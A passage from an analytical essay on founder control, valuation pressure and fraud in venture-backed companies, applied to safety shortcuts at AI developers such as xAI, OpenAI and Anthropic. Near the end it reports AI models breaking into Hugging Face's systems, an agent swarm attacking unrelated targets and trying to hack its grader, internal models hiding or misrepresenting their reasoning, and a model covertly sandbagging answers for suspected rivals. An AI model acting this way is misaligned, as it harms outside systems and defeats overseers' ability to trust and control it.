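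The public bought Class A shares, which carry one vote each, while Musk holds most of the Class B shares, which carry ten. Based on the share counts in SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, a later version of the prospectus, he owned about 46 percent of the company after the listing and had about 82 percent of the votes. Class B holders alone choose 51 percent of the directors, and only they can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director. According to Fortune (2026), a group of public pension officials pointed out that he therefore cannot be removed without his own vote.

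He could keep this position with far less than 46 percent. Class B shares generally turn into Class A shares when their owner sells them, and other people held only about 477 million Class B shares at the listing. If they kept theirs, Musk could sell all his shares except slightly more than 477 million Class B shares. He would then own less than 4 percent of SpaceX and have about 22 percent of the general vote, but he would still choose most of the board and nobody else could dismiss him. He agreed not to sell any shares for a year after the listing.

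Shareholders who object have few other options. SpaceX's bylaws let them sue directors on the company's behalf only if together they hold at least 3 percent of the shares, which was worth about $53 billion at the offering price. The bylaws also forbid class actions, so shareholders may lack much of the legal protection that normally comes with a listing, though SpaceX warned investors that courts might not enforce every part of these rules. A few days after the listing, SpaceX added an independent director, the venture investor Roelof Botha, but he can't outvote Musk. Bloomberg notes in *SpaceX Picks Sequoia’s Roelof Botha to Board Days After IPO* (2026) that Botha was finance chief at PayPal when Musk ran it.

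A founder's stated beliefs are not a reliable guide to his conduct. Elon Musk has called AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and in March 2023 he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training their most powerful models for six months. He founded xAI that year, and it has not been among the most careful developers. According to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, the company released Grok 4 in July 2025 without any safety report. It published one more than a month later.

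For most of 2025 xAI's safety team had two or three people, while rivals had dozens, according to two people who spoke to The Washington Post (*Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*). Safety staff at X repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could let people make illegal sexual images of children and celebrities. Devin Kim, an engineer, alleges in a lawsuit that xAI fired him in September 2025, before he was due to present safety problems to its leaders (Bloomberg, *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety*). In December the company gave all users tools to generate and edit images, and within weeks people were using them to make fake sexual pictures of real women and, researchers warned, of children.

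Nolan (2026) reports in *X-odus* that half of xAI's founders had left by February 2026, including Jimmy Ba, who had led research and safety. Musk attributed some of the departures to a reorganisation meant to make the company faster. A former employee quoted in Futurism's *Safety Last* gave another account, saying that Musk wanted the model to be "more unhinged" because he saw safety measures as a kind of censorship. If that is accurate, Musk may be sincere about the dangers of AI and still regard much of what other developers call safety work as harmful. Investors or regulators reassured by his warnings would then have misunderstood what he wanted.

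Musk answered complaints about the missing safety team by saying that safety is everybody's job and that Tesla and SpaceX make safe cars and rockets without such a team. But regulators oversee cars and rockets, and SpaceX loses the rocket when one explodes, whereas most of the harm from Grok's fake pictures fell on the people in them. SpaceX set aside more than $500 million for possible losses in court, only partly because of Grok, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* (Zeff and Dave, 2026). That is about 0.03 percent of the company's value at the offering price.

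Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies over sexualized images in November 2026. Virginia's attorney general alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to win tens of millions of users for a product that was falling behind (Rankin, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, 2026). New Mexico followed on December 1 and also sued Musk personally. It alleges that employees, testers and users had all given warnings (Bot Mutiny, *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok*, 2026). SpaceX's AI subsidiary replied that such images are abhorrent and that it tightened its protections promptly when people misused the tool. It had announced safety improvements with Grok 4.7 in September (Deutscher, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, 2026).

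Much of this evidence comes from anonymous former employees and from people suing the company, and no court has ruled on the states' claims. The evidence also doesn't prove that Musk's control caused the trouble. A developer that is behind its rivals has reasons to hurry no matter who owns it, and a board of outside investors might have wanted more users just as badly. The evidence does fit the view that control matters most after somebody has noticed a problem. By these accounts, staff saw the danger months before the scandal and told their managers, but no board majority or group of shareholders could have insisted on a delay against Musk's wishes.

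This kind of control can outlast the person it was designed for. If Musk died or became unable to work, his votes would presumably pass to his heirs or to the people who manage his trusts, and Bebchuk and Kastiel note that SpaceX has not disclosed who these people are. Outsiders cannot know their views on AI safety, and shareholders could not remove them.

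## Fraud in venture-backed companies and what predicts it

WeWork, OpenAI and SpaceX are well known partly because something dramatic happened at each of them, but plenty of founders have had as much power at companies where nothing newsworthy happened. A researcher has to count those companies too to learn whether founder control, high valuations or secrecy make dishonesty more common. Dyck and colleagues did this for fraud, using records of almost 79,000 American start-ups, and their study is the most direct test of the argument so far.

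### What the study counts as fraud

The researchers found 614 venture-backed companies founded since 2000 that had been accused of fraud. Each case involves an alleged lie or omission about something important, such as sales, technology or customers. The sample excludes bribery, insider trading and personal misconduct.

Frank, a start-up that served students, is one of the clearest cases. Its founder, Charlie Javice, told JPMorgan that it had about 4.25 million users, and the bank agreed to buy it for $175 million, or $41 a user. According to JPMorgan's lawsuit, Frank had closer to 300,000 users, which made the price more than $580 a user, and had fabricated data to support the larger number. In September 2025 a judge sentenced Javice to more than seven years in prison and ordered her to pay $300 million.

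Few of the other cases ended so clearly. The SEC brought 124 of them and federal prosecutors 77. Shareholders brought 204 class actions around or after a listing, and another 200 cases come from a database of court records. These cases cover 512 companies, some of which appear in more than one source. The evidence against the other 102 companies is weaker, consisting of 85 suits that judges dismissed or plaintiffs withdrew and 17 allegations or investigations known only from the news.

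The researchers kept the dismissed suits because judges often dismiss a case without deciding who is right. One judge sent investors in Spartan Micro to private arbitration, as their contracts required, and never assessed their claims. Keeping such cases is reasonable, but "fraud" in the results therefore always means alleged fraud.

### How common it is

Among start-ups that had raised at least $10 million, 1.85 percent had a known fraud case. In an average year, 0.48 percent were committing a fraud that was later detected, compared with 0.96 percent of listed American companies in earlier research. These figures don't show that start-ups are unusually dishonest, although private companies face less scrutiny, so more of their frauds probably stay hidden.

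The yearly rate rose from 0.11 percent in 2003 to 0.67 percent in 2021, while it fell among companies owned by private equity firms. Part of the rise may come from the study's sample, which includes only companies founded since 2000. Companies in the 2003 figure were therefore at most about three years old, while the 2021 figure includes large, mature start-ups, which attract more lawsuits.

Newly listed companies allow a fairer comparison, because they all have to publish similar information and lawyers watch all of them for lies. In the study's sample of about 4,100 listings, 8.6 percent of the venture-backed companies faced a class action within two years that no judge dismissed, compared with 3.4 percent of the others. Adjusting for industry, year, size and growth left a gap of 4.4 percentage points, or 54 percent of the average rate. Some of this gap may reflect falling share prices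 rather than lies, since class actions tend to follow sharp falls and venture-backed companies may have more of them.

Dyck and colleagues link the gap to the growing power of founders, because it is statistically clear only for companies that listed from 2013 onwards. But their estimates for the two periods are almost the same, at 4.5 points before 2013 and 4.3 points after. The earlier estimate is less certain because it comes from only 501 companies. So the gap may have been just as large before founders gained much of their power.

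### What comes before a fraud

The researchers followed each start-up year by year from its founding until it began a fraud, closed, went public or was acquired. They tried to predict when a fraud began rather than when it was discovered, because discovery depends on who is looking. In an average year, about one company in 1,500 began a fraud that later came to light. The researchers compared companies in the same industry and year, and estimated the effect of each feature while holding the others constant.

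| Feature of the company | Change in the chance that fraud begins, relative to the average |
|---|---|
| Founders control the board | +88% |
| Valuation is 10 percent higher | +28% |
| Investors own 10 percentage points more | −22% |
| Another 10 percent of its money came with an unusually high liquidation preference | +15% |
| One more investor | +8.4% |
| Share of investors who are not independent venture firms is 10 points higher | +8.4% |

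These percentages are large because fraud is rare. If 1,000 companies had founder-controlled boards for ten years, the 88 percent would amount to about six more frauds.

### High prices

Going by these estimates, a valuation about a third higher adds as much risk as a founder-controlled board. The researchers hold constant the amount a company has raised, so a higher valuation means that investors expect more for each dollar they put in. They think founders commit fraud partly because they are under pressure to meet those expectations. This is the best statistical evidence that high prices lead to dishonesty, as Jensen argued. (The study takes for granted that investors price start-ups on their prospects.)

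One of at least two other explanations is that a valuable company is a better target for a lawsuit because it can pay. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Litigation Against Venture Capital in the Unicorn Era* describes a former employee of the start-up Teespring who won a judgment against the company but allegedly found that it had no assets left, so he sued one of its investors. Many people with a good claim against a worthless company presumably never sue.

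Fraud can also cause a high valuation. The researchers had valuations for only a fifth of the company-years in their data, and they estimated values between funding rounds from the rounds before and after. Suppose investors value Tarnwood at $100 million in 2022, it starts faking sales in 2023, and the fake sales help it raise money at $500 million in 2024. The estimate for 2023 would be about $300 million, so the fraud would seem to follow a high valuation that it had helped to create.

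Another of the study's tests avoids this problem by using the average price of young companies across the sector when a start-up first raised venture money, which one company's lies can hardly change. When that price was one standard deviation above average, a start-up was 27 percent more likely to ever face a fraud accusation, with a chance of about 11.5 in 1,000 instead of 9. The effect remained when the researchers held the start-up's own price constant, which suggests that investors choose and watch companies less carefully when the market is hot. But the data divide the economy into only seven sectors, so the result depends on a small number of booms.

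Dyck and colleagues have since revised the study to cover 654 companies, and the direction of its findings has not changed. Davis, in *VC-Backed Startups Commit More Fraud, and Researchers Think They Know Why*, reports that the effect of hot markets is smaller in the new version, at 19 percent.

She also interviewed Tim Weiss, who thinks the current AI boom is exactly the kind of market that tempts founders into fraud, and who partly blames those who set unreasonable growth expectations. Weiss and Radoynovska's *Criminal Deception in Silicon Valley* (2026) uses court records of prosecuted founders to describe how they create a false appearance of success, act it out for their audiences and conceal the deception. This resembles the slide that Jensen described. The study doesn't show how many founders under the same pressure stayed honest. The test of hot markets covers only companies first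 funded by 2021, before most of today's AI valuations.

### Founder control

How much founder control matters depends on which cases the researchers count.

| Cases included | Number of cases | Extra chance of fraud with a founder-controlled board |
|---|---|---|
| All cases with enough data | 519 | 88% |
| Without cryptocurrency companies | 399 | 75% |
| Without dismissed suits and news reports | 435 | 70% |
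| Without class actions | 390 | 47% |
| Only class actions against newly listed companies | 204 | 42% |

The effect appears in all of these estimates, but 88 percent is the highest. The estimate falls most when the researchers exclude class actions. They could not tell when the frauds in those cases began, so they assumed the year of the listing.

Lawsuits could also make founder control look worse than it is. Suppose 20 frauds occur at founder-controlled companies and 20 at investor-controlled ones. Investors who control the board can remove a dishonest founder and settle quietly, but investors without control have to sue. If half the cases at investor-controlled companies were settled quietly, the study would count 20 frauds under founder control and only 10 under investor control. The researchers respond that regulators usually can't see who controls a private company's board. That is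 true, but investors can, and they bring many of the suits.

The check on newly listed companies helps here because public shareholders can sue no matter who controls the board. Founder control in the year before a listing still raised the chance of a suit by 42 percent. Companies that listed with extra votes attached to some shares were 80 percent more likely to be sued, an increase of 6.6 percentage points on an average of 8.3 percent. This measure might miss a company like SpaceX, whose bylaws forbid class actions.

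Founders who can talk investors into giving up control of the board may also be better at lying to them. To account for this, the researchers compared years when a company's founders controlled the board with years when the same company's founders didn't. Fraud was still more likely to begin under founder control, and the estimated effect was slightly larger than in the original comparison. A founder's character probably doesn't change much from year to year, so it is unlikely to explain the whole result.

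The founder's plans may change, though. Ryan Breslow founded Bolt, a payments company that investors once valued at $11 billion. A lawsuit alleged that he borrowed $30 million against the company's assets, failed to repay it and removed directors who tried to protect the company. The parties settled in 2024. If the allegations are accurate, his power over the board let him remove directors who objected, as critics of founder control would expect. But a founder might also seek control because he already intends to do something that directors would stop. Control would still help him do it, but the statistics would overstate how often control corrupts honest founders.

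Dyck and colleagues also compared governance with five founder characteristics as predictors of fraud: sex, age, attendance at a top university, experience starting companies, and whether the founder worked alone. Five measures of ownership, control and share terms had 5.6 times the predictive power of these characteristics. They conclude that "nurture" (governance) matters more than "nature" (founder characteristics). But they had no measure of honesty, so character may matter more than their data can show.

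Even with the governance measures, investors can't identify the dishonest companies. The full model explains about half a percent of the variation in when fraud begins. An investor who refused to back companies with founder-controlled boards would turn away about half of all start-ups, nearly all of them honest as far as anyone knows.

### Share terms and crowded cap tables

Even an ordinary liquidation preference can tempt founders to gamble, but the study tests only unusually high ones, which promise investors more than they put in. Suppose investors pay $50 million for half of Tarnwood, and it later sells for $100 million. An ordinary preference leaves the founders $50 million. If the investors have a right to twice their money, they take the whole $100 million, and the founders need a much bigger sale to get anything worthwhile.

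Companies that had raised more of their money on such terms were more likely to begin a fraud. The finding fits the theory of convex payoffs, but it is the least secure result in the table. Only 2.7 percent of funding, weighted by the size of the rounds, came with these terms. In the check on newly listed companies, the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A company may also accept harsh terms because it is already in trouble, which would give its founder other reasons to lie.

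Fraud was also more common where a company had many investors. When there are thirty investors rather than three or four, each has less reason to read the accounts and can hope that somebody else will. In an article for ECGI, a corporate governance research network, the researchers write that monitoring becomes "everyone's job and no one's job". Investors other than independent venture firms, such as wealthy individuals, mutual funds and sovereign wealth funds, may lack the time or expertise to watch a founder closely. AI developers have taken a lot of money from such investors, as well as from their own suppliers.

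### Opacity

The study provides less evidence about secrecy than the researchers suggest. They found more fraud at companies whose valuation or board was missing from the data, and some start-ups hide such facts by not filing a form that the SEC expects after a private share sale. The researchers take this as support for the idea that "opacity breeds fraud".

Their method doesn't justify that conclusion. They entered missing valuations as zero on a logarithmic scale, which stands for $1 million, so they were comparing these companies with companies valued at $1 million. Companies with missing valuations were riskier than that, but by the study's estimates they carried about the same risk as companies valued at $9.5 million, and less than a company at the typical recorded value of $23 million. So companies that kept their valuation out of the data were not unusually likely to face accusations.

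The true rate of fraud could still be higher, because fraud at a secretive company is harder to detect. Nisli (2026) points out that the SEC's routine examinations mainly cover firms registered with it, not young start-ups raising money privately. Lawsuit counts also miss undiscovered fraud, so the study leaves the effect of opacity uncertain.

### Little penalty for accused founders

To test whether fear of losing their careers could keep founders honest even where boards are weak, the researchers matched each accused founder with a similar one who had never been accused. In the six years after the first charge, the accused founders started about as many new venture-backed companies as the others. The estimated difference was 0.017 companies per founder, in favour of the accused.

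Prison does stop some of the accused from starting companies, and judges imposed prison sentences in 32 of the 77 criminal cases. The comparison also includes people who were never found guilty, and investors should not shun someone over a false accusation. Still, if investors strongly avoided founders accused of fraud, the accused as a group would have started fewer companies.

The investors who backed them do seem to suffer. Lyu and Shen found that after a start-up had cheated them, venture firms raised less money from their own backers, made fewer new investments, and chose and monitored companies more carefully. But one firm's caution doesn't stop another from backing the same founder.

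### Why investors may put up with fraud

In a November 2025 draft, Dyck and colleagues described fraud as a cost that venture investors are "willing to tolerate". Suppose strict oversight would prevent a fraud that costs a fund $10 million, but would also make founders more cautious and lower the chance of a $500 million success by 5 percentage points, an average loss of $25 million. The fund does better without strict oversight. If the fraud would also do $30 million of harm to customers, oversight would prevent $40 million of damage at a cost of $25 million, but the fund has no financial reason to count the customers' losses.

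According to the same draft, investors may also get more fraud than they want. Dishonest companies can take money that would have gone to better ones, and a large group of investors may fail to organise oversight that would benefit them all. The researchers did not measure what founders' freedom adds to successful companies, so neither the draft nor the later version shows whether there is too much fraud, even from investors' point of view.

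### From lying to investors to neglecting safety

The customers in that example are in the same position as people whom an unsafe AI model might harm, but most of the frauds in the study hurt investors. Investors were victims in 89 percent of the SEC's cases, and the general public in 6.5 percent. The general public were victims in 22 percent of the criminal cases. Frank could overstate its number of users to JPMorgan without endangering students. An AI developer could also be completely honest with its investors and still release a dangerous model.

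A few cases do involve safety or product quality. Shareholders accused the ride company Lyft of misrepresenting how often drivers and passengers were involved in sexual assaults, and Lyft settled for $25 million. Fitbit, which makes fitness trackers, settled for $15 million after shareholders accused it of knowing from its own tests that its heart-rate readings were inaccurate. Both cases are in the data because shareholders said they had lost money. The study would have missed safety neglect that harmed only customers and led to no fraud suit.

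Fraud and neglect can grow together inside a company. According to research described by the University of St. Gallen, employees of fraudulent start-ups often accept questionable practices at first because they believe the mission requires them. Technical failures, secrecy, harm to customers and misleading claims then accumulate, while managers dismiss or intimidate people who raise concerns. Staff who have learned to keep quiet about weak sales will probably do the same with bad safety test results.

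But a company can take safety shortcuts without committing fraud. Far more managers would probably cut a test from six weeks to two than would fake a customer list, so shortcuts could occur at many more than one company in 54.

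## Safety shortcuts at AI companies

Nobody keeps records of safety shortcuts the way courts and regulators keep records of fraud accusations. Researchers therefore can't count the shortcuts, and the evidence has to come from a survey, some interviews, the companies' own policies and what their employees tell journalists.

### A shortcut or a sensible trade-off

Every release involves some risk, since another month of testing could always find something. The two months of tests that Tarnwood was tempted to skip cost $40 million and prevented $80 million in expected damage, so skipping them would not be a defensible trade-off. They left a 2 percent chance of a $1 billion accident. Suppose another two months of tests would also cost $40 million but lower that chance only to 1.5 percent, preventing $5 million in expected damage. A company that counted every victim's losses in full would still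 release the model without the extra tests, so declining them is defensible.

A company takes a safety shortcut only if it skips or rushes a step that its own policy or accepted practice calls for, so replacing a test with a better one doesn't count. The definition includes accepted practice because a company could otherwise escape the charge by having no policy, or by rewriting its policy shortly before having to follow it.

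A company can also have honest reasons to rewrite its safety rules, because rules written in 2023 for a technology that hardly existed will contain mistakes. It counts in the company's favour if it changes a rule before the rule becomes expensive to follow, explains the change publicly and replaces the rule with something equally protective.

### Why safety gives way

One reason AI companies take safety shortcuts is that much of the harm falls on other people. Another is that everyone in a company can see what it loses from a delay, but not the accidents that testing prevented. If a manager skips a useful test a dozen times without an accident, colleagues will probably conclude that the test was a waste of time.

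Competition adds a third reason. Suppose Tarnwood and a rival will each earn $500 million from their next models if they launch together. Whoever skips the tests and launches first takes $100 million from the other, but also runs a risk of accidents that costs it $60 million on average. Tarnwood's earnings then depend on both companies' choices:

| | Rival tests | Rival skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
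| Tarnwood tests | $500m | $400m |
| Tarnwood skips the tests | $540m | $440m |

Tarnwood earns $40 million more by skipping the tests, whatever its rival does. The rival has the same incentive, so both skip them and earn $440 million, when they could have earned $500 million if both had tested. A company in this situation could refuse to slow down alone and still sincerely want a law that slows everyone.

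No share price appears in the calculation, and two family firms without a single outside investor would face the same choice. A high valuation makes the trap worse if investors also pay for being first. But somebody who sees an AI company hurrying can't assume that its valuation is the reason. There are at least four possible causes, and they predict different things:

| Cause | What it predicts |
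|---|---|
| Valuation on potential | Shortcuts before funding rounds and listings, and fewer of them at companies with large profits |
| Competition | Shortcuts around rivals' launches, at profitable companies too, and requests for rules that bind everyone |
| Government pressure | Changes that follow official threats, orders or contracts |
| Sincere belief in speed | The same choices even when the company has no money to gain from them |

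### Small start-ups before the boom

Bessen, Impink and Seamans (2022), in *Ethical AI Development*, surveyed AI start-ups between January and March 2021. They wrote to 3,790 companies, and 225 replied. These had 36 employees on average, and almost half had fewer than eleven. Fifty-eight percent had adopted ethical principles for their AI, mostly about things like bias and the use of personal data. Many of the companies with principles had never given up anything to follow them, such as a sale, an employee or a useful set of training data.

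Start-ups that had raised money from institutional investors after the seed stage (the first small round) were more likely to have ethical principles. This counts against the simple version of the argument, that investors' money makes companies abandon ethics. Investors may worry that a scandal would make a company harder to sell, so the hope of a profitable sale can make them more cautious about risks that a buyer would notice.

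The finding is weaker than it looks, though. Start-ups with funding were more likely to have principles, but those that made sacrifices for them tended to be the ones that shared data with large technology companies and had dealt with the European Union's privacy law. The survey also asked about funding rather than valuation, and a company can raise money at a modest valuation. *The Cost of Ethical AI Development for AI Startups* (2022), the published version, does not mention funding in its summary of the results. With a response rate of 6 percent, companies that were proud of their principles may also have been the most likely to answer.

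*Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence* (Winecoff and Watkins, 2022) reports interviews with 23 people at 20 young American start-ups. Many cared about scientific rigour, but their investors and clients either couldn't judge it or cared more about the business. So they advertised their products as "AI", a label they privately found meaningless, while trying to keep their daily work rigorous. One interviewee compared venture capital to rocket fuel and thought very few businesses needed it.

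In these accounts, the pressure distorted what founders told outsiders more than what they built, although it affected their modelling too. That fits Jensen's view that managers start by managing impressions. But we can't tell from 23 volunteers how common this is, and both studies describe companies from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. A start-up with eleven employees and a biased hiring tool can do harm, but not on the scale that the leading developers now warn about.

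### OpenAI's safety staff in 2024

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. The team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, was meant to find ways for people to control AI systems more intelligent than themselves. Both men left in May 2024 and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that the team never received the promised fifth. If that is right, OpenAI took a shortcut by failing to meet a requirement it had set itself.

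OpenAI launched GPT-4o that same month. The Washington Post later reported that staff had squeezed the safety tests into about a week to meet the launch date, and that the company had invited employees to a launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful. The launch came one day before Google's annual developer conference, which suggests that competition set the date. OpenAI raised money that October at a valuation of $157 billion, so the timing also fits the valuation explanation, though less closely.

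OpenAI's high valuation made it harder for employees to speak openly about safety. The company asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and under its terms those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The higher the valuation, the more they had to lose. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign even though the shares made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth. Few people would risk that much to speak freely. After Vox reported on the terms, Sam Altman apologised and OpenAI dropped them. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking companies to let staff warn the public about dangers.

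### Looser policies in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published policies on which safeguards a dangerous model needs. OpenAI revised its policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, in April 2025. Under the framework, OpenAI may not release a model with "High" capabilities until it has sufficiently minimised the risks, and for "Critical" capabilities it needs safeguards during development too. A critic objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that nobody can tell how much assurance would be sufficient. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI previously had to test whether a model could spread disinformation, but the revision made it optional to consider this risk.

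Critics paid most attention to a new clause under which OpenAI may relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the situation has really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions make the clause much better than relaxing the requirements quietly, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them. The clause is direct evidence for competition as a cause, because a rival's release triggers it.

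The Decoder notes that the revision came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The Financial Times had reported that the time given to testers fell from months to days. Faster tools could explain part of the change, but some testers complained that they had too little time.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. The first version linked each level of dangerous capability to a set of safeguards. It said this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards weren't ready, as quoted by PC Gamer. It also let Anthropic revise its commitments if other developers didn't match them. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentary from June 2026, says few people remembered that provision.

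The May 2025 version came closest to a rewrite under deadline. Anthropic was about to release Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under its third level of safeguards, which included protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the requirement so that it no longer covered theft by some insiders with access to the systems that handle the weights. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected at the time. The new wording may well have been more realistic, since stopping a skilled insider is very hard. But given the timing, Anthropic probably had the launch in mind when it made the change.

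In February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to pause. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said unilateral commitments made no sense while competitors were "blazing ahead", and the company also cited the lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reports. Anthropic replaced the commitment with non-binding safety goals and promised regular risk reports, some with outside review. It also listed safeguards it thinks the whole industry should adopt.

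Anthropic did not skip any test that its rules required, and it openly announced the change to its policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research group GovAI, describes how the original policy worked. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that GovAI largely accepted the company's reasoning, since Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard and an honest policy is better than a promise nobody will keep. GovAI also worried that other companies, many of which had copied the policy, would copy the retreat. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word. They have a point, because Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause when pausing was expensive, which is the only time such a promise matters.

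*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* blames Anthropic's valuation for the loosening of its safety policy. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it published the policy and $380 billion in the month it dropped the pause, and the commentary points out that its valuation was higher each time it loosened the policy. But the valuation rose at almost every funding round, so the same is true of nearly everything Anthropic did, including its most costly acts of restraint. The commentary's better argument is that investors paid a price based on years of fast growth and would be disappointed if the company stopped training new models.

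Competition would also lead to the same retreat, and it better explains why Anthropic wants rules that would slow all developers. An industry-wide slowdown would remove the risk of losing to a rival, but it would still hurt a share price that depends on growth. A sceptic can reply that Anthropic gives up little by asking for such rules as long as no government agrees to them.

Policies have also become stricter. OpenAI began rewriting its framework again in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI had concluded that another, Astra, might have reached the critical level for cyberattacks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes a swarm of AI agents that attacked targets unrelated to its task and tried to hack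 the program grading it. The damage was small, but it seems to have influenced OpenAI more than years of criticism had.

### Models that stay inside the company

The public can at least examine the models that companies release. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources to describe unreleased models that are far stronger than the public ones, and many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. In internal tests, the models have been hard to contain, and some have hidden or misrepresented their reasoning. Several researchers fear that executives will put profits before safety.

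This is evidence of danger and distrust, but not yet of a shortcut. The sources are anonymous, they fear a decision that executives have not made, and the companies have so far kept the models back. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it may hold back "even when it costs us".

Anthropic's spokesperson also pointed out that a model isn't safe merely because it stays internal. A company can use an unreleased model to write code and do research, including research on the next model, without customers or outside testers ever seeing it. If the company reserves its strictest tests for public releases, it can save time by not releasing the model. This shortcut would be hard to discover because there would be no product or published report to question.

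In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a 319-page report, and researchers found in the fine print a safeguard that users couldn't see. If someone appeared to be using the model to develop a rival's most advanced system, it would give them worse answers without telling them. Within about a day, Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible, though it kept the restriction. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* observes that outsiders could correct the mistake only because Anthropic had written it down.

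### Refusing the Pentagon

In February 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to remove its restrictions on Claude and allow any lawful use. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the defence secretary declared it a supply-chain risk, a label officials had previously reserved for foreign adversaries.

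Anthropic lost a $200 million contract and told a court that the dispute put billions of dollars of its 2026 revenue at risk. It had a reason to stress its losses in court, but the threat was real, since military contractors might have had to drop Anthropic. A federal judge blocked the government's measures in March. Nolan reports that in August the district court largely sided with Anthropic and found that officials had retaliated against it for its views. A divided appeals court upheld the supply-chain designation in September, and the company has asked the full court to rehear the case.

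If Anthropic's managers had cared only about protecting its valuation, they would probably have given in, especially in a month when they were raising $30 billion. Government pressure also gave them a reason to give in. Their refusal fits best with a sincere belief in limits.

Anthropic's public refusal also turned out to be good for business. Between February and May investors raised the company's valuation from $380 billion to $965 billion, and customers who wanted an AI company they could trust had seen it stand up to the most powerful customer in the world. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* seems right to observe that investors and customers noticed the refusal but paid no visible attention when SaferAI, a group that grades developers' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 and to 1.7 a year later. A valuation based on trust may therefore protect the kinds of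 safety that outsiders can see but do little for the tests and training decisions they can't.

Government action can also keep models off the market. On June 12, the government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two strongest models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it had to withdraw both models from everyone. *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) puts the interruption at twenty days. The evidence for the order was classified, so outsiders couldn't judge whether it was about safety. Whatever the order's purpose, the interruption shouldn't be credited to caution by Anthropic's managers.

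### A six-week delay

The best test so far of what a highly valued company will give up is Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model. Eleven days after the company's listing, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The delay runs from November to January and will last at least six weeks. Anthropic wants the time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei added that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company would wait longer if necessary.

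Anthropic has paused launches of new frontier models. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the next ones.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers carry on with other work during the delay. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

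The 14-day wait would do more if Anthropic kept to it as AI took over more of AI research. Lifland estimates that it would delay fully automated AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model, so their similarity doesn't confirm either one. Amodei wants a law that requires a wait of 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days so inadequate that it leaves him almost speechless.

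Amodei and his critics are measuring different things. A six-week delay can lose a company customers in a close race while doing very little to put off a danger that several companies are approaching together. But if Anthropic's capabilities will arrive only a few days later than planned, it hasn't given up much of its lead. The pause in launches may hurt it more, since customers pay for released models.

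Outsiders can't easily check what Anthropic gave up by delaying. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company might have finished training one generation and moved its computers to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose such a trick. Anthropic has started working with outside evaluators who have about as much access as employees, and they may be able to settle the question.

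Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to a Reuters report cited in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). Luria had suggested in September that investors might not mind appeals for caution as long as companies kept training models. Anthropic postponed some training, and its shares still rose. Investors may have been relieved that the delay was so short, or bought for some other reason, but the episode doesn't support the fear that shareholders will force a listed developer to hurry.

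Defenders of high valuations can argue that Anthropic's cash made the delay possible. Critics can point out that the delay was short. In September, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) observed that Amodei was very concerned about AI but not concerned enough to delay the listing. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) describes two weeks around the beginning of June when both companies warned that AI was advancing too fast, released stronger models and filed to go public.

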